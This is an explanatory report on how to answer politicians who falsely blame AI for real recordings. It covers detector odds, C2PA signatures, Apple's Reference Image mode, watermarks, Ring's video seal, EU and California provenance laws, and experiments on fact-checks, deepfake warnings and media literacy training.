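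As an invented example, suppose ElevenLabs' tool makes 30 percent of all convincing voice clones and the company's search would find 95 percent of those. The company would then answer "not ours" for every real recording and for 71.5 percent of fakes, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Similar answers from several large companies would be stronger evidence, since each rules out a different group of possible fakes. But they could never rule out a fake made with software on the forger's own computer.

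### Places and second cameras

Video gives investigators more to work with than sound. They can often work out where it was filmed, as Bellingcat did with the missile video from Minab. Geolocation works very well for exposing old or mislabelled footage, but it is less conclusive against new AI video because some generators start from a photograph. If a forger uses a real photograph of a politician's office, the video will show the right furniture and view from the window. Shykula and colleagues found that clips made from a real first frame were also the hardest for people to recognise as fake.

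Independent footage of the same event is stronger evidence than forensic analysis. Even a forger who could quickly make two matching videos would have to persuade two unconnected people to present them as their own. Such footage also doesn't become weaker evidence when a new AI generator comes out, as long as investigators know who held the cameras. But it seldom exists for a private conversation that one person secretly recorded.

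### What could settle the Moss recording

The order of the tests matters, because each one rules out a different explanation. Suppose an editor receives a clip like this one and initially sees a 50 percent chance that it is real, a 30 percent chance that it is an AI clone and a 20 percent chance that it is a human mimic. These figures are invented and, for simplicity, leave out the possibility that the clip was edited. The editor gets a clean result from Hive, then a voice match. Suppose the voice-matching software matches 95 percent of real recordings, 85 percent of clones and 5 percent of mimics.

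| | Real | AI clone | Human mimic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After a clean result from Hive | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| After a voice match as well | 84% | 14% | 2% |

The clean result makes a human mimic more likely, because a detector is as likely to pass a mimic's natural speech as the real speaker's. A second detector would add less information than a voice comparison, especially if both detectors tend to miss the same new generators. The Moss clip was tested with two detectors but was not given a voice comparison.

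Even 84 percent would leave a one in six chance of accusing an innocent person of lying. To do much better, the editor would need evidence from outside the clip, such as the original file from the phone, the rest of the conversation or accounts from other people who were in the room. Moss could help by saying which of the statements he denies and offering samples of his voice. The people who spread the clip also bear some responsibility, since one group's post drew at least 1.5 million views and the public still doesn't know where the clip came from.

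## Can provenance records refute a false AI claim?

The analysts who examined the Jeremy Moss clip had to infer its origin from its sound. A provenance record, information about where a file came from and what was done to it, would have given them a better starting point. A camera or phone can sign a recording at the time of capture. An AI system can watermark its output with a hidden signal that software can recognise later. The signature is far more useful than the watermark against someone who falsely blames AI.

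Suppose one in ten of the fakes that turn up in political scandals carries a readable watermark, and one in a thousand real recordings carries one by mistake. Finding a watermark then favours a fake by a likelihood ratio of 100. Finding none favours a real recording by a ratio of about 1.1 (99.9 divided by 90), so someone who had thought the recording equally likely to be real or fake should then be 53 percent sure that it is real.

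A watermark can support a true claim that AI made something, but refuting a false claim takes evidence that a camera or microphone captured the event, not just a missing watermark. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that WITNESS and its partners began building tools to provide such evidence about fifteen years ago, because people kept claiming that real footage from places such as Syria was false.

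### How a camera signs a file

The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Microsoft co-founded in 2021. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. Drawing on the explanation that C2PA publishes, a camera that supports the standard works roughly like this:

1. The camera computes a hash of the recording, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. One common method, SHA-256, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
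2. It adds statements about the recording, such as the time, the device and whether AI was involved.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches for the owner of the key. C2PA (2025) uses the same kind of certificate that secures websites.
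5. If someone later edits the recording in a compatible program, the program records the edit, computes a new hash and adds its own signature.

To verify the file, a viewer's software checks the signature, confirms that the certificate traces back to an authority on a trusted list, and recomputes the hash. If somebody has changed even one frame since the last signature, the new hash won't match the signed one.

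Viewers need more trust to verify an edited video, because the finished file doesn't normally contain the original footage and they can't recompute the original hash. Instead, they rely on the editing program to check the original's credential when it imports the footage and to record the result. Apple (2026) argues that this makes C2PA vulnerable at every point in the editing chain, because a viewer can't detect a failure along the way.

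Apple has a rival system to promote, but the criticism is reasonable. In its Reference Image mode, introduced on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, the camera sensor signs the raw data before any other software processes it. If the photographer wants a viewable reference, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, develop it with as little processing as possible and sign the result. The photographer can retouch the normal photo, and the reference image will still show what the sensor captured. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers this the most reliable capture method so far.

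### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid C2PA signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with a trusted key signed it, but not that the scene was what it appeared to be. An actor made up to look like a politician could take a fake bribe on camera, and the footage could still carry a valid signature. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that credentials can document how somebody produced a file but can't verify that the event occurred.

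A forger could also play a deepfake on a screen and film it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check that can tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat display. Apple runs a private fraud check on its sensor data and can withdraw trust from every image a suspect sensor has made. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this check looks for filmed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection.

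The camera itself may be insecure. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence, because its owner may be able to make it sign false statements. To do so, a camera needs a chip that its owner can't tamper with. Modern phones come closer to this than ordinary computers do.

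Even with these gaps, a signature makes a false AI claim harder to defend. A politician can simply say that AI made an unsigned video. If a secure camera signed the video, he has to suggest that somebody hired a lookalike, filmed a screen without triggering a depth check or broke into the camera. Each of these takes more work than typing a prompt, and investigators can look for the person who supposedly did it.

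A signature can't restore missing context, however. If someone starts recording halfway through a conversation, the camera will faithfully sign the half it heard.

### How AI watermarks work

When an AI system uses a watermark such as Google's SynthID, an encoder very slightly changes the picture or sound the system generates, in a pattern that people can't notice. A matching decoder later looks for the pattern. A well-designed watermark can survive some compression or cropping, which would break a C2PA hash. The watermark may contain information about the source, or just an identification number for a database record.

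Finding an AI system's watermark in a file shows that the file, or something in it, probably passed through that system. It doesn't show that AI invented the scene, because someone may have used the system to brighten a real photograph. If the watermark isn't found, any AI system that doesn't use it could still be the source.

The number in a watermark can also lead to a C2PA record that has become separated from its file. This is the most useful thing a watermark can do for a real recording, but it works only if somebody signed the recording and stored the record.

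Neither method helps much with written text. Young and colleagues note that C2PA covers text only in formats such as PDFs and Office documents, and that text watermarks are unreliable in short passages. Provenance technology is therefore unlikely to refute a politician who blames AI for a forum post or a group chat. Much better evidence came from the account details that exposed Mark Robinson and the other chat participants who embarrassed Paul Ingrassia.

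### Lost marks and misplaced marks

Watermarks and signatures can be lost from a file or end up on the wrong one. A lost mark mostly helps people who pass off fakes as real, but a misplaced AI mark can help someone deny a real recording.

An accurate provenance record can help someone falsely blame AI. Photo apps may use AI for minor touch-ups without the user realising. If an app removes a lamp post from a picture of a politician meeting a criminal, a platform might label the picture "modified with AI". The label would be accurate, but the politician could cite it as evidence that AI had invented the meeting. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original. Viewers could then see that the app had removed only the lamp post.

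The Microsoft team also worked out what a checker could conclude by combining C2PA records, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a compact description of a file that stays similar after small changes, so software can search a database for near copies. Of the 60 possible combinations of results, only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, a signed record matched the file exactly and was either attached to the file or recovered through a watermark. Fingerprints alone never gave high confidence, because different files can have similar ones.

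The report concludes that no method is foolproof and that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat all three. It still calls a digital signature on the original file "the only trustable protection" against claims that real media is fake. Signatures are more trustworthy than detectors, which can always make mistakes, but they are not the only protection, since witnesses and a second camera were enough to refute the claim about Kamala Harris's crowd. Microsoft also has an interest in a standard it helped create.

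### Video from a press camera

Suppose a news crew films a minister insulting voters, and the minister says AI made the clip. If the crew's camera has a secure chip and signs video, the newsroom can publish the clip with its credentials and let outside experts check the signed original. The minister would then have a hard time blaming AI.

Not every professional camera can do this. Young and colleagues mention new camcorders with C2PA built in, but Sony's service for individual photographers covers only still images as of December 2026. The record may also fail to reach the audience. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a report from a provenance summit in Tokyo, 小寺 (2026) says Japanese broadcasters can't yet carry C2PA records over the air.

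Press footage usually needs a signature least, because reporters can testify to what they saw and rival crews may have filmed the same event. Signatures matter more where few outsiders can go. The Tokyo report describes C2PA's role shifting from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real, partly because of the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster.

### A doorbell clip

The Randy Fine video came from a Ring doorbell. According to Ring (2026), every video downloaded from its cloud since December 2025 carries a digital seal, with no setup by the owner. Viewers can check the seal on Ring's website to confirm that a video hasn't changed since it was downloaded.

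Even trimming a second, adjusting the brightness or uploading a clip to a site that compresses video breaks the seal. Payne traced the Fine clip to a Facebook post by the homeowner, which later disappeared from public view, and Fine's opponent put a copy on X. Ring would probably label copies like these "not verified", as it would a deepfake. Fine could run one through Ring's site and truthfully report that Ring had failed to verify it.

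The homeowner could answer him by sharing a fresh link from her Ring app, if she still has the recording. This wouldn't work if she had turned on end-to-end encryption, because Ring can't verify videos encrypted that way. If she hadn't, the company may well have a copy on its computers. Fortune (2026) explains that common doorbell cameras lack the memory to store much video and routinely send it to data centres.

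A verified link would be strong evidence that the doorbell recorded somebody at the door and that nobody altered the video after it was downloaded. It wouldn't establish that Fine was the man at the door. Fine could no longer plausibly suggest AI was involved, but he could still say, as he did, that he didn't remember being there.

### A secret phone recording

Suppose an aide secretly records a politician on her phone and sends the audio to a friend through a messaging app. The friend forwards it to a reporter. When the story breaks, the politician says someone cloned his voice.

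The aide's phone probably never signed the audio, because Apple's Reference Image mode makes still pictures. The user also has to choose the mode in advance, which restarts the camera in a special state. Someone who realises halfway through a meeting that she should record it is unlikely to have time to do this, even to take a photograph.

If her phone signed the audio, the messaging app might still remove the record, or compress the sound so that the hash no longer matched. A watermark could lead investigators back to the stored record, but the mismatch would remain. Young and colleagues class this as a low-confidence result and advise against showing it to the public, though forensic experts could use it as a lead. The reporter's best option would be to find the original on the aide's phone.

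Many scandals start with recordings that reach the public without a signed original, such as the leaked audio in Tamil Nadu, the conversation that Mubarak Ardol blamed on AI and the Moss clip. Provenance records therefore help least with these recordings, which need them most because witnesses and second cameras are also hard to find.

Wider use of signatures could even make things worse for the aide. Suppose 5 percent of real recordings and 0.1 percent of fakes carry a valid signature. A viewer who was 50 percent sure that a recording was real should still be 49 percent sure after learning that it has no signature. If 90 percent of real recordings carry one, a missing signature should lower the viewer's confidence to 9 percent.

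That reasoning would be wrong for a clip that came through an app that strips nearly every signature, because real and fake clips would both arrive without one. But a politician could still ask why this recording has no credentials when most real ones do. Viewers who don't know that the clip came through such an app may find this persuasive. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file on this alone.

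### What signing costs an anonymous source

A signature is useful because it narrows down where a recording came from, and an anonymous source wants to hide that. Suppose the aide's file gives only the time and the phone model. If the politician obtains it, he can work out from the time which meeting she recorded. If eight people attended and two of them own that model, he has two suspects.

Apple argues that C2PA can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular person or device. C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't deal with people's identities, which users can choose to add. But a file can identify someone without naming them. If a manufacturer gives each camera its own certificate, anyone who finds the same certificate on an anonymous leak and a holiday photo can connect the two.

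Apple protects photographers' anonymity by putting the same signature on every Reference Image. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Microsoft has described other ways to protect signers, ranging from pseudonyms to stronger anonymity, and has released a prototype of the most protective ones. None of these methods protects a source who can be identified from the time of the recording alone.

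A newsroom can reduce the risk by acting as an intermediary between the source and the public. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that receives signed footage of police violence, checks it, removes details about the person who filmed it and passes on the edited version with a new signature. A newspaper could do the same for the aide. Readers would have to trust the newspaper's word about the original, but the politician wouldn't get the aide's file.

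### Who signs recordings in 2026

Google's Pixel 10 supports the C2PA standard, as do cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its system for sharing proof of capture to individual photographers, who need a licence. Gregory lists OpenAI and TikTok among the other companies using C2PA.

Apple's entry could matter more than any of these because so many people take photographs with iPhones, but for now the mode works only on the newest Pro models. Fstoppers' *Apple Gives Photographers More Control With the iPhone 18 Pro* reports that people couldn't capture reference images in China or the European Union at launch. Apple lets other companies build viewers for the images, and it planned to add SynthID support later in 2026.

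Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates in the wider effort behind Content Credentials, but membership is a poor measure of how many recordings people sign. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to find no record until C2PA becomes more common. They also found that platforms display the records very differently, so a user who learns what a symbol means on one site may misread it on another.

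### Do credentials make people trust real footage?

A valid signature refutes a lie in public only if people notice the signature and believe it. Most of the relevant experiments concern labels on AI material rather than signatures, but they show how people can misread such signals.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. People treated a label about the image as if it were about the truth of the claim. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a similar result for text, in which AI labels reduced trust even in true headlines.

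People also draw conclusions from missing labels. When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more believable, even after researchers explain how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Similarly, putting credentials on some real videos could make people doubt real videos without them. That doubt would help a politician deny a real recording that lacks credentials. This is a guess based on research on warnings, though, and people may respond differently to a mark of authenticity.

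The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. People on social media now know they are looking at such a mixture, so a mistaken AI label on a genuine clip may reduce trust in it more than it would have a few years ago.

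A direct test would show people an authentic video of a politician, followed by his claim that AI made it. Some would then see a valid credential, some a "not verified" notice and some nothing. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) separated the effect of a label from the effect of the recording by attaching provenance labels to speech clips at random, regardless of whether the speech was real. The test should also include the politician's supporters, who may stand by him whatever the credential shows.

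### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), this requirement has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that break this requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

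Article 50(2) should make it easier to show that a recording is fake. It gives almost no help to someone holding a real one, since the duty to mark content falls on AI companies, not camera makers. Many forgers use tools whose makers ignore the law, so the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a recording is real. People may still believe unmarked recordings more readily if they come to assume that every fake carries a mark.

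California's SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act*, took effect on August 2, 2026 and covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to The National Law Review. Makers of these systems must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems generate, offer users a visible one and provide a public tool for checking. The act requires the visible disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as this is technically feasible, but Young and colleagues doubt that such a disclosure is feasible.

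A second law, AB 853, extends these duties in stages. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what people post, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it. This could help with the doorbell clip if the platform preserves a link to the original record after compressing the video.

The duty most relevant to false AI claims falls on makers of recording devices, which include cameras, phones with cameras or microphones, and voice recorders (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* (California Legislature) requires devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028 to embed, by default, a hidden disclosure of the manufacturer, device and time. The aide wouldn't have to plan ahead, because her phone would add the disclosure to an ordinary voice recording. She might not know it was there, though, which makes her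 easier to trace.

The law has large gaps. It doesn't apply to devices already on sale, so a phone from 2027 can keep making unmarked recordings for as long as it works. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. The law also doesn't expressly require a secure signature, and Young and colleagues warn that platforms may display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. If a platform showed a false date beside a real video, the person in it would have a good reason to call the video fake.

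The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, an analysis for legislators, describes the prospect of sorting content on a large scale as "either authentic or artificial". Many recordings won't fit either category, because some are genuine but lightly edited with AI and a great many will carry no mark at all.

### Which measures help most

A measure's usefulness against a false AI claim depends on how strong its evidence is and how often that evidence exists. The table ranks the main measures from most to least useful.

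| Measure | Press camera's video | Doorbell clip | Forwarded phone recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure signature at capture | Strong, if the camera signs video | Strong, but Ring adds its seal later | Usually never made, or lost on the way |
| Seal added on download from the maker's cloud | Seldom available | Strong for an untouched copy | Seldom available |
| Newsroom's signature | Confirms who published it | Confirms who published it | As good as the newsroom's checks |
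| Ordinary metadata | Weak, because people can edit it | Weak | Often missing |
| No AI watermark | Almost no help | Almost no help | Almost no help |

Ring's seal ranks below a secure signature made at capture because it can't show what happened to a video before the download. But it may refute more lies in practice, since it works automatically on a common household camera, and most people have never used a camera that signs its recordings.

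The laws rank in a similar order of usefulness. California's rule for recording devices could eventually help with all three recordings, its platform rule could help a record reach viewers, and Europe's marking rule mainly helps people who truthfully say that something is fake. The device rule would help much more if phones signed audio securely and left out anything that might identify the owner. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends starting with material whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and evidence for courts. That is sensible for institutions that control their own cameras, but it leaves out the aide who records on her phone. For at least several years, her recording will depend on a reporter who can examine the original, protect her identity and persuade the public that the checks were sound.

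## What else answers a false AI claim?

A reporter who has examined the aide's original recording can tell the public that the politician said the words. By then the politician may already have gained some support by blaming AI, and the correction has to undo that gain.

### A fact-check that arrived at once

Schiff and colleagues tested such a correction in a spring 2021 experiment, in which 2,518 American adults read about a politician's offensive remark. Some saw no reply, and some saw the politician deny the story as false and misleading. Others saw the same denial followed by a short statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation saying it had found evidence that the politician did make the remark.

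The denial alone raised support by a borderline 0.08 standard deviations. When the fact-check followed the denial, support was 0.01 lower than after silence. Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's gain. But the margin of error was about 0.09 either way, so the politician may have kept most of the gain or ended up slightly worse off than after silence. The fact-check also had an unusually small gain to remove, only about half the average from such denials.

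The conditions favoured the fact-checkers because their statement came straight after the denial, everyone in that group saw it, and the politician didn't respond. In real life, many people hear a denial and never see the correction. Fewer than 2 percent of the participants clicked on further material about spotting fake news and deepfakes when the researchers offered it. If only 30 percent of the people who heard the denial saw the fact-check, the average gain would shrink from 0.08 to about 0.05.

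The denial also concerned a written story and didn't mention AI. Grohmann and colleagues tested a deepfake claim about real video, but they didn't show any group a fact-check.

In a Brookings article, Schiff and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers examine the politician's denial as well as the original story. A newsroom that has verified a recording can also put its evidence in the same article as the denial, so that readers see both together, much as the participants did.

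### When the denial is true

The participants couldn't tell whether the politician's denial was honest, so the results also suggest how an innocent person would fare. Most of the deepfake claims that Schiff and colleagues tested against video gained no significant support. They point out that people who rebut actual deepfakes may therefore get no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

Fact-checks may not fully repair the harm to these people. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians and standard fact-checks did not undo all of the harm. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), researchers warned participants that a video was fake before showing it to them, then asked whether the person it concerned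 was guilty. Most still relied on what they had seen, including some who said they believed the warning. How the researchers framed the task may partly explain this.

A fact-check may therefore leave liars about where silence would have left them, while the victim of a deepfake may still be worse off than before the fake appeared. This gives newsrooms a strong reason to check a recording before they publish it. If the audio attributed to John Waldron was fake, as seems likely, some readers may have kept a bad impression of him even after The Black Wall Street Times retracted its story.

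### Questions that are hard to dodge

When a recording is disputed, asking the person in it whether they said or wrote the words is better than asking whether the recording is real. The American Prospect (2026) describes a deepfake that the National Republican Senatorial Committee made of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. It shows him appearing to read his own old social media posts, with a tiny "AI Generated" label in the corner. If a reporter asked Talarico whether the video was real, he could truthfully say no, and viewers might wrongly conclude that he had never written the posts. Asking whether he wrote them would avoid this confusion. The Prospect doesn't report that he disowned the posts.

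A guilty person can exploit the same ambiguity in the word "real," which may mean that the event happened, that the voice is his, or that nobody has edited the file. More specific questions give him fewer ways to mislead without lying.

| Question | Truthful answer open to a guilty person | What could expose a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the recording real? | "Someone has edited it", if anyone trimmed it or added captions | Very little, because the answer is so vague |
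| Did you say these exact words? | "Yes", or "I don't remember" if he has forgotten | The original file, or other people in the room |
| Were you in that room that evening? | "Yes", or "I don't remember" if he has forgotten | Diaries, receipts, photographs |
| What did you say just before and after? | An account of the context | The rest of the recording |

Each specific lie also adds a chance of being caught. Suppose every false answer has a 20 percent chance of being contradicted by evidence, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is then 20 percent for one lie, 36 percent for two, and 59 percent for four. In the earlier example of a politician with 10 points to gain and 20 to lose, lying stopped being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reached one in three, so a second question would make it a bad choice. Real answers are seldom independent, since one witness may contradict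 them all, but extra questions still increase the risk.

An honest person risks much less by answering, although anyone can get a date wrong. Reporters should send the clip and questions in writing, allow time to check a diary, and avoid treating a corrected detail as a confession. They should also report a refusal to answer without presenting it as proof. Jeremy Moss's spokesperson left such a question unanswered, and a lawyer may advise even an innocent client to say nothing.

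It helps to ask early, before a politician publicly denies something and would be embarrassed to take the denial back. If Randy Fine's office had said in writing who had asked him about the doorbell video and whether he remembered the porch, he would have had less room to reinterpret the office's confirmation later.

Witnesses are most useful if reporters question them separately before playing them the recording. If two people independently remember the same unusual phrase, forgery is a poor explanation.

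Publishing the full recording makes it harder to complain of selective editing, the complaint Kyle Roche's former firm made. A newsroom should also say when the recording was made, who has held it since and which checks it has passed, leaving out anything that would identify a confidential source.

This openness also helps people whose denials are true, because a clip's suspicious history is often the best sign that it is fake. But publishing the clip may do harm that no later correction can undo. A newsroom that has only an anonymous file and no witness can report the dispute without playing the audio.

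### What general warnings do

Governments and news organisations often try to prepare the public by warning that deepfakes exist. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested such warnings in two experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In one experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each half also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

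On a seven-point scale, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. It made people more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart.

The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise might have surprised them. Of those who saw a warning, 35 percent agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24 percent of those who saw none. The warning also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion. Some people therefore came away with a false belief about his record, although nobody in the experiment had denied anything.

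Ternovski and colleagues put the warning directly above the video, where people could reasonably take it as a hint about that video. A news report heard a week earlier would probably have a weaker effect. A politician's reminder that anything can be faked usually comes much closer in time to the recording.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment that gave the warning separately from the news being judged. Some of the 897 Canadian participants watched a video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. All participants then judged whether the events in eight news items had really happened. The video raised the odds of a "fake" verdict by 16 percent, or about four percentage points for an item that half of people would otherwise call fake. It did so for both real and invented news, and did not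 make people better at telling them apart.

This effect is much smaller than the one in the Romney experiment, and the groups did not differ significantly on a broader measure of bias towards answering "fake". People who were already familiar with generative AI were less likely to call news fake. So there is good evidence that a bare warning makes people doubt real material, but it doesn't establish that people become more distrustful as they learn more about AI.

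Warnings help people who truthfully call something fake, because they make viewers doubt it. But warnings help liars at least as much, so they are a poor way to protect only honest people.

### Training people to recognise true material

Practical advice works better than a warning alone. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on identifying deepfakes improved detection. In the Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports similar gains from written information and from games. But someone who falsely blames AI is disowning a real recording, so whether trained viewers still accept real recordings matters at least as much as whether they detect fakes.

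*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) measured both. Participants judged 15 images, 10 of them fake, after one of five kinds of training or none. The analysis covered 1,112 people in the main experiment and 561 in a repeat. The table leaves out two kinds of training that didn't significantly improve detection in either experiment.

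| Training | Fakes spotted | Real images accepted | Fakes spotted, repeat | Real images accepted, repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |

Illustrated tips worked best, and Geissler and colleagues conclude that they don't make people more sceptical of real images. The main experiment can't establish this, because acceptance of real images was four points lower after the illustrated tips, and the margin of error includes a drop of up to nine. The results for those tips were more reassuring in the repeat, but acceptance of real images was more than eight points lower after the game. Two weeks later, people who had seen the illustrated tips were still significantly better at spotting fakes in the repeat,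 but not in the main experiment. Some of the advice, such as looking for extra fingers, will stop working as image generators improve.

The high share of fake images in the experiments makes the training look more useful than it would be in ordinary life. If three in four images were real, the main experiment's figures imply that people would judge 78.6 percent of images correctly after illustrated tips and 78.3 percent without them. The repeat experiment's figures imply a gain of three percentage points.

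In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) tested tips for trusting true news as well as tips for doubting false news. Among 3,919 Americans, the tips that encouraged trust made people accept and share more true stories, while those that encouraged scepticism made people share fewer false ones. Both kinds helped people tell true from false. A mixture of the two worked best when 75 percent of the stories were true, which Altay and colleagues consider the most realistic proportion.

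The mixture is the most promising lesson for this problem because it gives people reasons to believe a well-sourced recording. It should also be fairer to someone whose denial is true than encouraging trust alone, which could lead people to believe a newsroom that a forger has fooled. But the experiment concerned news stories, and no politician told the participants that AI had made them. In a better test, researchers would teach people to ask who made a recording, who else was present and whether an original exists, then show them a true denial and a false one.

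### Penalties and free speech

Fact-checks and better questions have consequences for a liar only if voters punish the lie. A party could also punish it through its code of conduct, by withdrawing its endorsement from a candidate who knowingly blames AI for real words. It could act within days, without a new law. But a party that wants to keep a seat is a poor judge of its own candidate, and the Talarico video came from a party's campaign committee.

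An election authority would be more independent, but giving it the power to punish false denials is dangerous. Officials could punish an opposition candidate for truthfully saying that a government had forged a recording. A rival could also file a complaint just before the vote and benefit from the accusation even if it later failed. In the United States, a law granting this power would face constitutional problems. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours, and several justices argued that the proper answer to a false statement is a true one.

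Penalizing false AI claims would mean punishing some honest people by mistake. Suppose that 40 of every 100 candidates who blame AI are telling the truth, and that an authority decides each case with a voice detector that misses 30 percent of fakes, roughly as Hive did in the Podonos test. The authority would wrongly punish 12 of those 40. Others might keep quiet about a real deepfake because they couldn't prove it was fake. A penalty should therefore require proof that the words were real and that the speaker knew it, which would exempt all the disputed cases and anyone who had honestly forgotten.

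Defamation law already offers a partial remedy when a politician falsely accuses a particular person of forgery. Saying "my opponent faked this tape" could damage an innocent person's reputation, whereas "AI made it" names nobody. An American public figure who sues has to prove that the speaker knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the truth. That is usually difficult to prove, but a politician who remembers saying the words knows that nobody forged them. A private person, such as a homeowner whose doorbell camera recorded the politician, generally faces a lower standard.

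A lawsuit is too slow to protect an election, and a rich liar can use one to intimidate reporters. People who truthfully say a recording of them is fake still take a risk if they blame the wrong person for forging it. They are safer saying exactly which words they never spoke, offering voice samples, and leaving investigators to identify the forger.
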